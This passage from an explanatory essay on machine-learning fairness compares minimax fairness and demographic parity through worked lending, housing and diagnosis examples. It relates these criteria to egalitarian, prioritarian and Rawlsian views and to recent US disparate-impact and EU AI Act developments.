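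The guarantee is weaker for small groups because the formula weights each group by its size. With ε at 0.005, the predictor's error may exceed the best model's by up to 5 percentage points in a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, and by up to 50 points in one that makes up 1 percent. The general method needs about four times as much data to give the same protection to a group half the size. If each person belongs to only a few groups and the developer can list those groups, about twice as much is enough. The method can't protect groups that the inputs don't reveal, such as the bank's two groups of applicants with identical files.

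## What each criterion is for

All the refinements of minimax fairness aim to make predictions more accurate. A patient wants an accurate prediction, but a job applicant usually wants the job. The reasons for choosing a criterion therefore depend on whether the model provides a prediction or something people want, such as a job.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, separate the two by assigning a benefit to each combination of decision and outcome. A group's expected benefit, E[V | A = a], is the average over its members. Suppose that every positive decision is worth 1 to the person who gets it and every negative decision is worth 0, whatever the outcome. Then:

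E[V | A = a] = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

Demographic parity therefore means equal expected benefit. For a diagnosis, suppose instead that a correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. With the error rate as the group risk, this gives:

E[V | A = a] = 1 − R_a(h)

Minimax fairness maximises this benefit for the group that gets least of it. The two criteria thus differ both in what they count as a benefit and in how they compare groups:

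| Aim | Every positive decision is worth the same | Only a correct prediction has value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit for all groups | Demographic parity | Risk parity |
| Highest benefit for the worst-off group | Highest possible minimum approval rate | Minimax fairness |

### Sharing out a good

Suppose a city has 100 subsidised flats, and 200 people from each of two groups apply. If the city gives 50 flats to each group, every applicant has a 25 percent chance. Any other division gives one group a lower chance, so equal rates are also best for the worst-off group. When a good is scarce and worth the same to everyone, the two aims in the left-hand column lead to the same policy.

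The city might still use a model to predict who will pay the rent on time, and choose those most likely to pay within each group. Jones and colleagues' impossibility result suggests that equal shares could then lead to more unpaid rent, because a fair representation discards group information that helps to predict payment. The city has to weigh that cost, but the result doesn't affect its reason for wanting equal shares, which was never to improve the predictions.

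### Getting a diagnosis right

The result matters much more for a hospital. Patients want useful information from the model and gain nothing from equal rates of positive diagnoses, so losing any of that information makes the model worse for them. Minimax fairness suits this case better, although the worst-served group isn't always the one that loses information.

A hospital still has to decide what counts as being badly served. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the same threshold, their ordinary chest X-ray model wrongly cleared sick Black patients more often than sick white patients. It also correctly cleared healthy Black patients more often than healthy white patients. Which group the model serves worse depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the model serves Black patients worse, but the overall error rate might not show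 this.

Zhang and colleagues also note that the lowest worst-group error achievable in practice is hard to determine. They therefore use minimax fairness as a relative standard, calling a model fairer than a baseline if its worst-group error is lower.

### Loans that help and loans that hurt

A loan benefits only borrowers who can repay it. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a correct positive decision earns the decision maker 1 and a wrong one loses 0.5. A bank with these payoffs profits on average from lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is above one third. If a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, borrowers gain on average only when their chance is above one half. The bank can therefore profit from lending to people whose chance is between one third and one half, even though these loans leave them worse off on average.

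Parity can add to this harm. Suppose safe borrowers repay with a probability of 90 percent and risky ones with a probability of 20 percent. Group a has 80 safe and 20 risky borrowers, and group b has 40 safe and 60 risky. A borrower gains 1 by repaying and loses 1 by defaulting. On average, a loan to a safe borrower is worth 0.85 to the bank and 0.8 to the borrower, while a loan to a risky one costs the bank 0.2 and the borrower 0.6.

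| The bank's most profitable policy | Approvals (a, b) | Borrowers' total benefit (a, b) | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no fairness condition | 80, 40 | 64, 32 | 102 |
| With equal approval rates | 80, 80 | 64, 8 | 94 |
| With equal benefit | 75, 40 | 32, 32 | 76.75 |

Without a fairness condition, the bank lends to all the safe borrowers. This is also the minimax policy, with group error rates of 12 and 16 percent. To equalise approval rates as cheaply as possible, the bank also lends to 40 risky borrowers from group b. This doubles the number of loans to group b but reduces the group's benefit to a quarter of what it was.

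Equal benefit produces an even stranger policy. Group b already has the highest benefit it can get, so the bank has to reduce group a's. The cheapest way is to lend to all 20 risky borrowers in group a and refuse 25 of the 80 safe ones.

Wilms and Heitz prove that such policies can be optimal. For any level of benefit a group is to receive, the decision maker does best by applying a threshold to the members' probability of success, though the rule may select people below the threshold instead of above it. To prove this, they take two people with different probabilities and change their chances of a positive decision while keeping the group's average benefit the same. If the change raises the decision maker's gain, the original rule wasn't optimal, and only threshold rules can't be improved this way.

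Demographic parity counts every approval equally, so the decision maker can always replace a less promising person with a more promising one from the same group. The optimal rule therefore selects people above the threshold. If the benefit also depends on the outcome, selecting people below the threshold, which some researchers call "cherry-picking", can become optimal.

### The levelling-down objection

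The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If equality is good in itself, then making everyone blind would in one way improve a world where only some people are. Critics of this view find that absurd because the change benefits nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that the field has more or less defaulted to strict egalitarianism, which judges justice only by equality, and that enforcing group fairness in this way causes avoidable harm. The experiments in which parity methods made predictions worse for every group support their claim about harm.

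An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several. Blinding everyone would make the world more equal but much worse overall, so an egalitarian has no reason to do it. The philosopher Campbell Brown, whom the same paper cites, adds that critics must explain what it means for one thing to be better than another "in a respect". The egalitarian's reply defends equality as a value, but it doesn't help a developer who enforces equality as a strict condition, which must be met however much harm it causes.

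For scarce goods, a better reply is that moving them between groups isn't levelling down. If the city moves a flat from group a to group b, group b gains what group a loses, though people may still object to the transfer. The levelling-down objection applies when one group loses and the other gains nothing, as when a bank with plenty of money refuses creditworthy people in one group to match the rate in another. It applies most directly to equal risks, which by Lemma 3.2 never leave any group better off than the minimax model does.

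Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that policies satisfying common fairness definitions typically do worse than some other policy on every goal the decision maker cares about. In their example of college admissions, following such definitions can produce a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared. When that happens, the constraint harms the groups it was meant to protect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies constraints that make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

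This criticism may not apply to demographic parity when places are limited. Suppose a university admits the same share of each group and chooses the best-prepared applicants within each. If the last person admitted from group b is less prepared than the last from group a, the university can't admit more people from group b without lowering the average preparation of the class, and it can't raise that average without admitting fewer of them. The policy is therefore Pareto optimal for these two goals, although the university has to use group membership to carry it out.

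Equal approval rates have no such defence in the loan case, because they cost the bank money and hurt group b. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' advice to design policies around their consequences fits this case well. But following it requires knowing the consequences, and supporters of parity often doubt that anyone can learn them from the records.

### Why someone might still want parity

Suppose the bank's records are wrong about group b, and its 60 supposedly risky applicants would repay 90 percent of the time. With equal approval rates, the bank then makes 80 good loans in group b instead of 40, and the group's benefit rises from 32 to 64, the same as group a's. Equal approval rates are then much the better policy, even though they looked harmful on the records. The impossibility result doesn't apply here because it assumes that the test data have the same bias as the training data.

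Ceccon and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors, including underdiagnosis among people who get worse medical care. A critic can answer that a developer who suspects the labels should replace them, as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced health costs. That answer is convincing when the institution has a better label, but the employer had only managers' ratings.

Parity can also serve a purpose when the labels are right. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers by their employment prospects. It systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. Even if those groups did have worse prospects, accurate scores would have directed help away from people partly because employers were less likely to hire them. Equal access would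 have changed this, but reducing the error for the worst-served group would not have.

Demographic parity would give disabled job seekers an equal share of support, but they have a claim to more if they gain the most from it. Parity is a reasonable default when an institution wants to correct unequal access but can't measure need. If it can, it should allocate support by need.

The most practical reason for demographic parity is that an auditor can check it on the day of the decisions, without outcome data. Defenders of minimax fairness can fairly say that a gap in approval rates is a reason to investigate but that closing it shouldn't be the target. Defenders of parity can answer that worst-group error may be no more informative than the gap in approval rates if it is calculated only from approved applicants.

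The impossibility result has no bearing on this use of parity. Calculating an approval rate doesn't remove anything from the model.

### Is minimax fairness Rawlsian?

Zhang and colleagues describe minimax fairness as similar to "Rawlsian Max-Min fairness", and many other papers make the same connection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society.

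Rawls's principle applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. He judges them by people's prospects over a whole life, measured in goods such as income, wealth and opportunities. A model's error rate isn't one of these goods, and the group with the highest error rate may not be the least advantaged. In the Adult census data, for example, men are the richer group but have the higher error rate, so a developer who minimises worst-group error prioritises men.

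Rawls also gives fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. Under fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they were born into. In hiring, this is closer to Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion than to minimax fairness. Rawls avoided calling the difference principle "maximin", partly because economists used that name for a rule about choosing under uncertainty.

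Minimax fairness therefore needs its own justification, and there is one for diagnostic models. Patients in the worst-served group can't object that another model would have given every group a lower error rate than theirs, because every available model leaves at least one group with an error rate that high or higher. This argument doesn't depend on Rawls, but it holds only if accuracy is what patients need from the model.

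### Equality, priority and maximin

Minimax is only one way to express concern for badly served groups. Parfit contrasted equality with the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who holds this view doesn't care about gaps as such, so they have no reason to level down. The priority view also differs from maximin, under which only the worst off count.

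The earlier choice between Models S and T shows how much these views can differ. The table adds Model U, which is Model S with extra errors for group b. The groups are the same size. The last column counts the worse-off group's risk twice.

| Model | Risk of group a | Risk of group b | Gap | Worst-group risk | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| T | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 1.08 |
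| U | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Strict equality leads to Model U, maximin to Model T, and priority to Model S. A developer who holds the priority view would prefer T to S only if each point of risk in group a counted more than 25 times as much as a point in group b. The priority view may be the best answer to the problem of the hard-to-predict group, since it gives that group extra weight without letting it alone determine the choice of model. Its drawback is that someone has to choose the weight, which equality and maximin don't require.

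Wilms and Heitz cover all three views, along with sufficiency, which requires every group to reach some minimum level of benefit. They give each view its own fairness score:

- **Equality:** minimise the difference between the groups' expected benefits.
- **Maximin:** maximise the expected benefit of the worst-off group.
- **Priority:** maximise total expected benefit, with more weight on the disadvantaged group.

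They then look for decision rules where neither the decision maker's gain nor the fairness score can be improved without worsening the other. For every one of these scores, such rules apply a separate threshold to each group. Earlier theorems covered only the case where the decision maker had to achieve full equality. A bank's moral view changes where its thresholds lie, and sometimes whether it selects people above or below them, but the bank doesn't need a new kind of model.

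In the lending example, maximin and priority both lead to the bank's original policy, because it already gives each group the largest benefit that the bank's information allows. Of the three principles, only equality requires the bank to make someone worse off.

The best trade-offs depend only on the payoffs, the group sizes and the distribution of success probabilities within each group. Estimating those distributions is easier than predicting each person's outcome accurately, but biased labels distort these estimates too. The theorem also assumes the decision maker can set each group's rule independently. The law may forbid using group membership for this, though Wilms and Heitz describe a trained model that learned group-specific thresholds without receiving the group as an input.

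### Selection rates in American law

American employment law uses selection rates to identify practices that an employer may have to justify. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants. The ratio is 74 percent, so the practice fails the test.

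They note that computer scientists often use this ratio to measure whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law. Under the guidelines, however, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer may also keep a procedure with adverse impact after validating it, for example by showing that it predicts job performance.

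Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, sets out three steps for a disparate-impact claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparity.

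The law therefore does not require equal selection rates, and a good prediction can justify unequal ones. The last step resembles a search for a Pareto improvement, and Wilms and Heitz suggest that their method can help establish whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Federal enforcement has changed sharply since April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability. McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) reports that the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funding in December 2025. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its equal credit regulation, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

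The turning point for employment was the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. According to the opinion, selection procedures should be presumed to be job-related. The Justice Department said employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose.

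Former EEOC leaders dispute this reasoning, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the law's bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that only Justice Scalia signed.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't repeal Title VII or bind the courts, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims. The Office of Personnel Management has removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review found that the agency's agenda projected final action in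 November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had yet appeared. The EEOC voted on 28 October to withdraw its separate guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records.

### Bias in data under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the data behind high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" (quoted in Ceccon and colleagues) and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't set a selection rate or name a fairness metric, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that it doesn't define what providers must do in practice.

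Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers hiring and credit.

Providers can't measure either criterion without knowing who belongs to each group, a problem the amendments also address. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a allows providers to process sensitive personal data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.
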